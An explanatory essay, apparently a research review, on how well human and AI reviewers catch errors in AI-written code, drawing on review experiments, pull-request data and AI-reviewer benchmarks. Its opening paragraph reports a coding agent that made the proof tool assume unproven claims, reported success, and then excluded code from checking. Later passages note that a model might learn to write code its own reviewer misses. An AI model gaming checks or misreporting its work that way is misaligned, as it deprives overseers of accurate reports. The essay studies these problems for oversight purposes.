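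The agent also tried to avoid the proofs. When it could not prove some claims, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from checking. Some code legitimately needs exclusions, so they cannot be banned outright, and a person has to look at where the agent uses them. Philipp concludes that people must still compare the specification with the published standard it is meant to follow.

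Several of these programs are prototypes, but an established project has also accepted machine-written proofs. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for existing Rust code, some of which have been accepted into CortenMM. Human reviewers at CortenMM still decide whether each specification is appropriate and whether others can maintain the proof.

Cryptography suits this method because published standards define the right answer, but no standard defines what the shop should do with a voucher. Proving that the payment retry never makes a customer pay twice would require an assumption about what a timeout means. If the agent assumed that a timed-out charge takes no money, the proof would succeed and customers would still pay twice. A reviewer would need the same knowledge of payments to check the assumption as to check the code, but the assumption would at least be written down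 in one line.

### A harmless-looking change on a critical path

Osmani's rule would catch the payment retry, because it changes payment code. Other changes can do the same damage without touching payment code. Suppose an agent tidies a shared function that formats order numbers, so that A-1042 becomes A1042. The change affects one line in a folder of general utilities. But the checkout program also uses this function when it writes the list of timed-out payments, and the payment company's records keep the hyphen. The nightly job searches those records for A1042, finds no payment, treats the order as unpaid, and charges the card again, so the same 200 customers a day pay twice.

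A rule based on file names would put this change in the lowest tier. To sort it correctly, someone has to know that the finance team's job depends on the format, which is the same knowledge that careful review was supposed to require. Osmani has coding agents sort incoming pull requests, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones they rate as safe. That helps with a long queue, but an agent without access to the finance team's repository will probably rate the missing hyphen as safe, and a few minutes may not be enough to correct that rating.

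Risk ratings also go out of date. Osmani describes projects that gain users while their developers keep working as they did when nothing serious could go wrong. One remedy is to read a random sample of the changes rated safe, which checks the ratings as well as the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check for AI companies, in which independent auditors would pick important pieces of work, some at random, and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

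The best reply to the hyphen example is that a well-designed system shouldn't let a formatting function charge anybody's card. The shop could route all charges through one payment service that accepts only existing order numbers and allows only one successful charge for each. The nightly job's request for A1042 would fail, and an employee would see an error message instead of the customer being charged twice. People would read changes to that service closely and could be far more relaxed about the rest. An automatic check could reject any new code that contacts the payment company directly.

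Threedots.tech's article applies the same idea to a program's layers. Its author often doesn't read the code for what users see if it looks and works as expected, because the critical code is elsewhere. This is sensible for layout, but a page that displays customers' product reviews handles untrusted input, and a mistake there can let an attacker run code in other customers' browsers. Under Osmani's rule, a human would review that page.

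With boundaries like these, fewer people need to understand the whole system, and they need to do so less often. But someone still has to find everything that belongs inside them. The finance team's nightly job also charges cards, but its code is in a separate repository. A developer who knew only the checkout program could build the payment service, move every charge they found into it, and miss that job.

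## Can people find errors by reading code?

A colleague who works with the finance team could tell the developer that the new payment service omits the nightly job, but only if they noticed the omission while reading the change. Both people who want reviewers to understand the whole system and people who would review only the riskiest code assume that informed readers usually notice such problems in the code they read.

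The strongest support for the assumption that people can find errors by reading code is old. Kamalı and colleagues recount that Michael Fagan reported finding most errors through inspections before testing began, and in some cases as many as 80 percent. Other industrial studies had similar results. The program's designer and coder took part in these inspections, so at least some participants understood the program well. Modern review is much lighter. Çalikli and Bacchelli note that developers often miss even common security flaws that are easy to detect, and that early evidence points to reviewers' attitudes and habits as a significant cause.

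### A test with everything on one screen

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on machine-written assertions, the short conditions that some researchers want people to review in place of code.

The experiment used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion about its result, all written by older OpenAI models. An assertion was incorrect if, in at least one case, it would raise an error even though the function did what its description required. Each programmer received ten items, each showing a function, its description and one assertion. Four of the five versions of an item also included a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume that the function itself was right, judge whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately, and rate their confidence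 from 0 to 5.

Participants recognised only 49 percent of the incorrect assertions as incorrect. They could still tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, because they accepted 74 percent of the correct ones and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, whereas someone who guessed would accept both equally often.

Even so, a reader like this is a weak filter. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, 20 of them wrong, and the reader performs as these participants did on average:

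right assertions accepted = 80 × 0.74 ≈ 59

wrong assertions accepted = 20 × 0.51 ≈ 10

share of accepted assertions that are wrong = 10 ÷ 69 ≈ 15 percent

This reading lowers the share of wrong assertions from 20 percent to about 15, but the reader also discards 21 correct ones. Asking readers how confident they were would not help much, because average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not the reader judged it correctly.

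The widest gap came from a function called "common", which takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion builds its own version of the answer for comparison. It goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and that occurs exactly once in the function's answer:

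| Value from the first list | In the second list? | Copies in the function's answer | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | No | 0 | No |

This produces [1, 1], which differs from [1], so the assertion fails even though the function is correct. The condition about occurring exactly once counts copies in the function's answer, which has one, rather than in the first list, which has the repeats. It is misleading because it looks like the rule against repeats.

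Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this wrong assertion rejected it, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Each assertion received about 14 judgements on average, so these two percentages probably come from about a dozen people each. The function is also the most extreme of the 26. For another function, 82 percent rejected the wrong assertion, but only 18 percent accepted the correct one.

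Even the correct assertion about "common" can miss bugs. It requires every returned value to be in both lists and the answer to be sorted without repeats, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. In this experiment, "correct" means only that the assertion raises no false alarms. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose only slightly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (a correlation of 0.18).

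Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that explanations would help, but comments did not improve accuracy overall. Even exact comments brought no significant benefit, although people who had them spent the longest on each item, about 115 seconds compared with 94 for people with no comments.

The most harmful comments left something out. One described the values returned by "common" as sorted and present in both lists, which is true but omits the rule against repeats. Accuracy with these incomplete comments was 54 percent, significantly lower than with exact comments. It was 63 percent with no comment, though that difference could be chance. Confidence was significantly higher with incomplete comments (4.25) than with no comment (3.99). An agent's description of a change can likewise be true but leave out a failed check.

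Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The developers did best when they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause, which quickly revealed missing requirements. They used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 it only confirmed an earlier suspicion. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, including 7 of the 11 that were wrong. The sample is tiny, but it supports the advice to look for a counterexample before anything seems wrong.

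The main experiment has several limits. Its functions were self-contained and only a few lines long. Kaufman and Murali argue that the age of the models matters little because the experiment measured people, but newer models make different mistakes, which could be easier or harder to spot. Participants came from American universities and software companies, and about two thirds were professional developers. The researchers had set out to study comments, so the comparison between correct and incorrect assertions was exploratory, though the difference was large.

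The experiment also did not test knowledge of a system. Participants had everything they needed on the screen and still accepted half of the wrong assertions, so missing context cannot explain those mistakes. Having the relevant facts in view was not enough for reliable review, but the experiment does not show whether reviewers do better with those facts than without them.

### Why readers miss errors

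Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what a machine has written, or that it may be harder to refute a wrong logical statement than to confirm a correct one. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A reviewer inclined to accept machine output would be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and check less than one otherwise would. Spinellis cites research from several critical fields in which people accepted wrong recommendations and overlooked problems that the automation had failed to handle. In the payment retry example, a reviewer could make both mistakes by approving the code that makes the second charge and not noticing that no test counts the charges.

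Experiments have found little sign that reviewers trust code more when they are told a machine wrote it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, and labelling it as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that also found no extra trust. In one, by Huang and colleagues, students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written. In the other, by N. Tang and colleagues, people who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into checking it and performed better.

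Complexity had a clearer effect. The 385 participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. This fits the idea that people miss errors because they are hard to find, whoever wrote the code.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to test whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. They gave 32 practitioners four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and swapped the labels between participants. Participants looked at passages longer when they had the AI label, by up to 60 percent for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, a sign of how closely someone is reading, hardly changed.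 The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

Labels can't reproduce the way models write. Spinellis argues that a second person can often catch a colleague's slip or misapplied rule because they think differently, but that a model's faulty code still looks right because the model generates probable text. The misleading condition in the assertion about "common" is a good example. But this argument has not been properly tested. A proper test would give reviewers real human errors and real model errors that were otherwise equally hard to find.

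Reviewers can also overestimate how much they understand. In what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. According to Spinellis, the original study tested how well students could explain devices such as a sewing machine, a can opener and a photocopier. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for many other kinds of knowledge, such as facts or procedures. A reviewer who knows that the shop records timed-out payments in a list may feel they understand how it handles timeouts, until someone asks what reads the list.

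Spinellis applies a study of household devices to software by analogy, saying it "could well apply" to code. The confidence ratings in the assertion experiment are more direct evidence. Programmers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and an incomplete explanation made them more confident.

Spinellis also draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they need the same skill to judge their own performance, and infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty code. Kaufman and Murali found no support for this in their task, where neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. With only 86 people, though, the study could have missed a modest effect, and years of programming are not the same as familiarity with one system.

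The best-known early warning about misplaced confidence is a 2022 Stanford study by Perry and colleagues. As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The study is now mainly of historical interest because participants were writing code, not reviewing it, and the assistant is long obsolete.

### Does knowing the system help?

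Reviewers believe that catching and repairing model errors requires understanding the whole system. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people explained why they found AI-written changes harder to approve than human ones. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was that a change might not fit the project's context or unwritten constraints. Plausible-looking code with hidden errors came up 46 times.

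*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) examines which review comments at Microsoft helped the programmer who wrote the change. According to Entropic Thoughts, a blog that discusses the research, programmers found on average only 33 percent of reviewers' comments useful when the reviewers had no previous experience of that part of the code. Comments became more useful as reviewers gained experience, and reviewers typically learned fast.

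Microsoft's programmers likewise told Bacchelli and Bird that colleagues who knew the files gave deeper feedback. But a comment can be useful without identifying an error. Authors may be grateful for a better name or a simpler loop, though a single comment about the nightly job would matter more than twenty of those. Also, no one assigned reviewers to files at random, so those who knew the code may also have been better programmers, or may have known from working with the author which comments would be welcome.

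*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a small experiment by Hanam and colleagues on change impact analysis, in which a program works out what else a change can affect. With its help, the 11 practitioners and students reviewed code quickly and found more bugs. This is evidence that information from beyond the changed lines helps people find errors. But a tool supplied that information, which slightly weakens the case that reviewers need to know it themselves.

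No trial appears to have directly tested the most important claim about reviewing generated code, that catching non-local errors requires knowing the system. To test it, researchers would plant such errors in AI-written changes and give the same changes to people who know the system and to equally skilled people who do not. This would be hard to do because learning a real system takes months. Researchers could instead spend a day or two teaching half the participants about a medium-sized program. They should also include a group of newcomers with good search tools and documentation, because engineers disagree about whether reviewers have to know the system beforehand or can look things up as they review.

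Without a trial, a rough calculation at least shows how knowledge and attention might combine. To catch a non-local error, a reviewer needs the relevant fact and must also see what it means for the change:

chance of catching the error = chance of having the fact × chance of noticing the error with it

Suppose that readers who have the fact notice half of such errors, roughly the rate at which participants rejected wrong assertions. Someone who knows the system and has the fact nine times in ten would catch 45 percent of the errors (0.9 × 0.5), while a newcomer who has it one time in ten would catch 5 percent. These numbers are invented, except for the one-half figure, which is approximate and comes from a different task. They show how both sides could be partly right, since knowing the system could make a reviewer nine times as effective and still leave more than half of the errors undiscovered.

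### How people review agents' pull requests

In everyday work, many agents' changes get no human attention that leaves a trace. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars:

| Recorded review | Share of agents' pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI only | 22.7% |
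| By people and AI | 12.0% |
| By people only | 3.9% |

People working without AI therefore account for about one in ten of the pull requests that had any review. These figures understate human attention, because Duma and colleagues count pull requests that someone approved without comment as unreviewed. Most of the data are from the first half of 2025. Later figures from Agarwal and colleagues, which cover only merged changes, show far fewer going without human review by early 2026.

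Duma and colleagues also compared agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects. People took part in reviewing almost equal shares of the two, 30.1 percent and 30.8 percent. Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers for 25 percent of the human-written ones and 8 percent of the agents'. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at the failed check. The researchers classed all other comments as human review, except those about other automation, so human review includes remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

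Reviewers say they are warier of AI-written changes than of human-written ones. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 52.7 percent reported high or very high initial trust in the correctness of human-written changes, and 15.5 percent did for AI-written ones. When the author was human, 78 percent considered that person's track record. When AI wrote the change, 57.5 percent considered the expertise of the person who prompted the model, and 32 percent considered the tool's reputation. Doubt about who owned a change would make 29 percent stop and ask for more information if AI had written it, compared with 15 percent if a human had. In their separate analysis of responses, reviewers' extra reluctance to accept AI-written changes without explanation did not vary clearly with their experience of code review.

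They are similarly wary when deciding what evidence to accept. When checking difficult logic, 53 percent said they sometimes trusted a human author's reasoning, but only 15 percent would trust an AI's output because its tests passed. More ran or inspected the tests for AI-written changes than for human-written ones (65 percent compared with 52), yet fewer considered tests of the risky behaviour sufficient grounds for approval (24 percent compared with 41). Most preferred to reason through the critical cases themselves rather than treat passing tests as proof.

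That preference is a little worrying because, in the assertion experiment, programmers' own reasoning was right only slightly more than 60 percent of the time, and their confidence did not indicate when it was wrong. Working through the dangerous cases should be more reliable than a general impression of correctness, but the survey did not test this.

Over time, reviewers seem to act less warily than their answers suggest. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the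 last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who repeatedly find little wrong stop looking hard. They argue that people who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. The fall in comments doesn't show that reviewers inspected less closely, because better code would also give a careful reviewer less to comment on. The changes did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But experienced reviewers may have got better code because they had learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly, so habituation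 is plausible but unproven.

Human review has also thinned on pull requests with no detected sign of AI use. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human comments per thousand lines on these pull requests fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate.

If lenient review were letting many more errors through, developers should have to repair AI-written changes more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines this at one company by checking whether the developer who wrote a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were evidently just busier. After the researchers allowed for this, the remaining difference in fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be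 chance.

This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers call it only suggestive. They could not tell whether a fix involved the same files as the earlier change, and they missed repairs by other developers. They also looked only 14 days ahead, so they might have missed a double charge that a customer first noticed on a monthly bank statement.

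## Can AI reviewers supply the missing context?

An AI reviewer can open hundreds of files in a few minutes, so it might find relevant facts more often than a person who is new to the system. In the shop, it could search for code that reads the list of timed-out payments and find the nightly job within seconds. If AI reviewers did this reliably, nobody would need to keep the whole system in their head just to catch errors. So far, though, AI reviewers have been better at finding facts than at working out what those facts mean for a change.

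### From the diff to the repository

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that is given the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines, and asked to list the problems. This is fast, but even a very capable model can't tell whether the payment retry is safe by reading only its twelve lines.

A team can instead have a program pick out related code in advance and add it to the model's instructions. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they reviewed code worse with this extra material than with the diff alone. No model found more than 31 percent of the issues that people had raised. *AACR-Bench* (2026) suggests that this is because automatic searches often select irrelevant code, so the model learns little beyond the diff and reliably catches only problems such as spelling mistakes and style violations.

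Newer AI reviewers are coding agents that can search the repository and run commands. They usually start with the diff and the project's history, then check one thing after another until they write a list of comments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, classified the steps that ten models took while reviewing. Reading and searching made up 75 percent of the steps, and running code only 8 percent. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews were finished by step 17, and half of Claude Opus 5's by step 35.

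Running the code sometimes settled questions that reading it could not. For a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, Opus 5 ran the new code on archived web pages and reported that the code extracted identifiers from only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

OpenAI has the best-known evidence that this design works better. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training a model specifically for review improved the results further. People judged the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The drop in false alarms makes sense because a reviewer that sees only the diff may flag a check as missing when it exists in another file. The paper reports only the combined effect of repository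 access and running code, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

Even with full access to a repository, an agent sees only the parts it chooses to open, and a large company's repository can contain more than 100,000 source files.

### When a comment is worth making

An AI reviewer that mentions every possible problem will soon have no readers. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

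value of a comment = chance it is right × harm avoided − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

With invented figures for the shop, take a reviewer that is only 20 percent sure the retry could charge customers twice. The error would cost €5,000, checking the comment costs €50 of somebody's time, and a false alarm costs another €100 in lost trust:

0.2 × €5,000 − €50 − 0.8 × €100 = €870

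The same reviewer is 95 percent sure that a variable has a misleading name. Fixing the name would save €20, and checking the comment costs €25:

0.95 × €20 − €25 − 0.05 × €100 = −€11

The doubtful comment is well worth making, and the nearly certain one isn't.

OpenAI accepted missing some real errors in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. A team can instruct the tool to report only the most critical and certain problems, to report everything, or to do something in between. A team that asked for certainty would probably never see the comment about double charges. The formula also requires an estimate of the harm, which a reviewer can't make well without knowing how the shop uses the code.

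Checking a comment can also require knowing the code well. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing the model's comments on Trębacz's own old code, then discovering after an hour of digging that the model was right. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge its AI reviewer's comments, and they still found it hard when they didn't maintain the code. A correct comment about an unfamiliar part of a system may therefore do little good unless someone understands that part or has time to investigate it.

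Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much thinking an AI reviewer needs to find issues that people had already confirmed. With even a small fraction of the thinking the writing model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues, since showing that a change is wrong usually takes less work than producing it. But as the reviewer did less thinking, the share it found fell faster on code written by Codex than on human code. A team that cuts back on AI review may therefore see the largest drop in detection on AI-generated code, the kind it produces most. The test included only known issues, so it gives little information about errors that no reviewer had found with any amount of thinking.

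In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own. Authors changed their code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent for comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both, but the evidence is indirect because authors can't respond to errors the reviewer doesn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said OpenAI was already seeing people do this.

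### Bugs with a known history

Many tests of AI reviewers count how often a model repeats what human reviewers wrote, which penalises the model for finding something they missed. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, instead built CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The public part has 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects.

About half are bugs that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. The others were found later. To trace each one to the change that caused it, the researchers noted which lines the repair altered or deleted, then used the version history to find the pull request that had last touched those lines. That pull request may only have tidied the code, so a language model checked whether it had introduced the bug. The researchers then examined a sample of 40 bugs from both groups by hand and judged 37 to be genuine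 and detectable from the information available.

This method probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. If the shop stopped the double charges by changing the nightly job, the history would lead to that job's author, and the retry would not be collected.

Each agent received the project as it stood at the time, with the change and its description but no later history, and nobody told it that there was a bug. It wrote a list of comments, most serious first. Three language models then judged whether any comment described the known bug. The best agent used Claude Opus 5:

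| Comments counted | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Averaged over the two groups, the share found within five comments rose from 47.7 percent with Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, to 71.9 percent with Opus 5 in July. Newer models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher. CRBugBench does not measure false alarms, so a team can't tell from these numbers how many of the other comments would waste its time.

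Yang and colleagues built their collection half from bugs that reviewers had caught and half from bugs that reviewers had missed, so the 50 percent they report for people alone only reflects that choice. The 82.1 percent they report for people and the agent together follows from the same split (50 + 64.2 ÷ 2). It is fairer to compare them within each half, where the person and the agent reviewed the same changes. The agent found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people missed, and missed a fifth of those that people caught. This is good evidence for using both, though the collection leaves out bugs nobody has noticed.

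Agents did worse when the evidence lay outside the diff. After allowing for the size of the change and other differences, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. At that ratio, an agent that caught half of the less visible bugs would catch about 72 percent of the visible ones. Repository size made no detectable difference, which is encouraging for the use of agents on large systems.

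Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further bugs from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8 percent of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may partly reflect company knowledge that is missing from the models' training data, which probably includes much of the open-source code.

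Yang and colleagues argue that agents fail mainly at diagnosis. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of their reviews and commented on that file in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. Like the programmers who judged assertions, the models often missed the bug even with the faulty code in view.

However, an agent can open the right file and still lack the relevant fact. Any agent reviewing the retry would open the checkout program's code, which contains the error, but might not know about the nightly job. Some failures that look like poor diagnosis may therefore be due to missing context. The researchers read through 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed and found that many of the failures involved behaviour elsewhere in the repository or in outside libraries.

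A few agents made mistakes because they trusted what they read. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

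### Patches that pass the tests

If a team lets an AI reviewer approve changes, the reviewer's verdicts need to be right as well as its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Zax Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested verdicts on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests for their task. The researchers ultimately labeled 35 correct and 55 plausible but wrong, nearly all of the 55 because they failed stricter tests.

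Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole Django repository, run code and write their own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers registered their plan for Opus in advance, but the results for the other two models are exploratory.

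The table's last column estimates what would remain after review if 16.7 percent of incoming patches were wrong. The stricter tests reject that share of passing Django patches in a much larger collection of agents' work.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Share of accepted patches still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 12.5% |
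| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 10.3% |

For Opus at high effort, 1,000 incoming patches would include 167 wrong ones and 833 correct ones:

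wrong patches accepted = 167 × 25/55 ≈ 76

correct patches accepted = 833 × 33/35 ≈ 785

share of accepted patches that are wrong = 76 ÷ (76 + 785) ≈ 8.8 percent

The best reviewer cuts the share of wrong patches roughly in half, from one in six to one in eleven. That is useful at about twelve cents a review, but every setting still accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. Zax Shen develops a tool that requires an AI review before code goes out, so there was no commercial reason to make the reviewers look weak.

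More effort helped all three models, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. At low effort, Opus approved some patches without any reasoning, including 6 of the 37 wrong ones it accepted.

The largest doubt is whether the patches labelled wrong really are wrong. A model compared each failing test with the original problem report and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report may not require what the test checks. It found a clear requirement in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those six. No person has confirmed these judgements. If all 32 patches are acceptable, only 24 of the 861 patches accepted in the calculation (2.8 percent) would be wrong, but about two thirds of the reviewer's rejections would be false alarms.

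So with the same reviews, either 3 or 9 percent of accepted patches are wrong, depending on what the software was supposed to do. As in the voucher example, a reviewer with access to the repository can't determine the intended behavior if the team never decided on it.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than their verdicts, and a team that checks only the verdict will miss useful warnings. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. This count is rough because models also labelled the reviews. The reviewing models may have treated the defect as unimportant or outside the request, but Zax Shen and colleagues could not tell which.

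Familiarity with Django did not seem to help either. Opus reproduced many of the official fixes completely when asked to write them from the problem reports alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64 percent of the wrong patches for those problems, but only 27 percent for problems whose fixes it recalled only partially. It may have approved patches that resembled the fixes it remembered, or the problems it recalled completely may have been harder.

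The 45 percent can't be compared with the programmers' results in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, which used short statements about tiny functions. The models judged patches to a large project, and those patches were chosen because they had already passed the project's tests.

### When the same model writes and reviews

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz considers this a risk because a model might learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag. The writer and reviewer can also share errors without such learning. If a model treats a timeout as proof that no money moved, it may write the retry and then approve it for the same reason.

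Part of the problem is easy to avoid by starting a new session for the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of patches they had just written. When a model rated its patch in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch would outscore a failing one 99 percent of the time. When the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it, this fell to between 89 and 92 percent, mainly because it overrated failing patches. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

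A new session doesn't remove the bias entirely. In a medical-image experiment in *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers in a fresh session without knowing the source, and were still more likely to accept their own errors than another model's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were similarly lenient towards wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models. The effect could well extend to code, but neither result comes from reviewing changes to a real system.

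Using a reviewer model from a different vendor helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are highly accurate or come from the same developer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) also found shared errors in programs written by different agents. The researchers repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Five agent systems, using models from several companies, produced 48 working versions, which the researchers ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many versions confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points.

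People also made shared mistakes in 1986, so the problem is not unique to models. Having several versions still helped, with average failures falling from 387 to 131 when three of them voted on each answer. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and under 30 percent when one model had written every version.

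Those experiments concern writers. The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, who had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 contest problems and then review each other's programs and their own. The reviewer could correct the program but not run it:

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
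| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex repaired most of its own errors, so a model can catch its own mistakes. Claude repaired a few more of Codex's errors, but Claude was also the better programmer, which may fully explain the difference. On Claude's ten wrong programs, the outside reviewer did no better than Claude, and it broke 13 programs that had been correct. Ten programs is a small sample, and contest problems require no knowledge of a wider system.

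Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, of which ten were code and the rest were tutorials and talks. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two by Claude found 42.7 percent.

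Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the apparent gain from mixing models may have come from using a better reviewer. On the code samples, a single review by Claude had the best balance of errors found and false alarms, even though Claude had written the code. Song's automatic scoring was also crude, and may have scored reviews in English too low because the planted errors were described in Korean.

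Using real code from CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change into one list of comments. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0 percent of the bugs that had been caught before merge and 53.6 percent of those caught later. With reviews from three different models, the figures were 66.8 and 52.8 percent. Using different models did not find more bugs here, although the agent that combined the reviews may have discarded some good comments.

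The Django results show a similar pattern. Of the 55 wrong patches, 21 got past both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort. One model accepted 26 wrong patches and the other 28, so if their misses had been independent, they would be expected to share about 13 (26 × 28 ÷ 55). The overlap may be partly because both models come from the same company, but some patches are probably hard for any reviewer.

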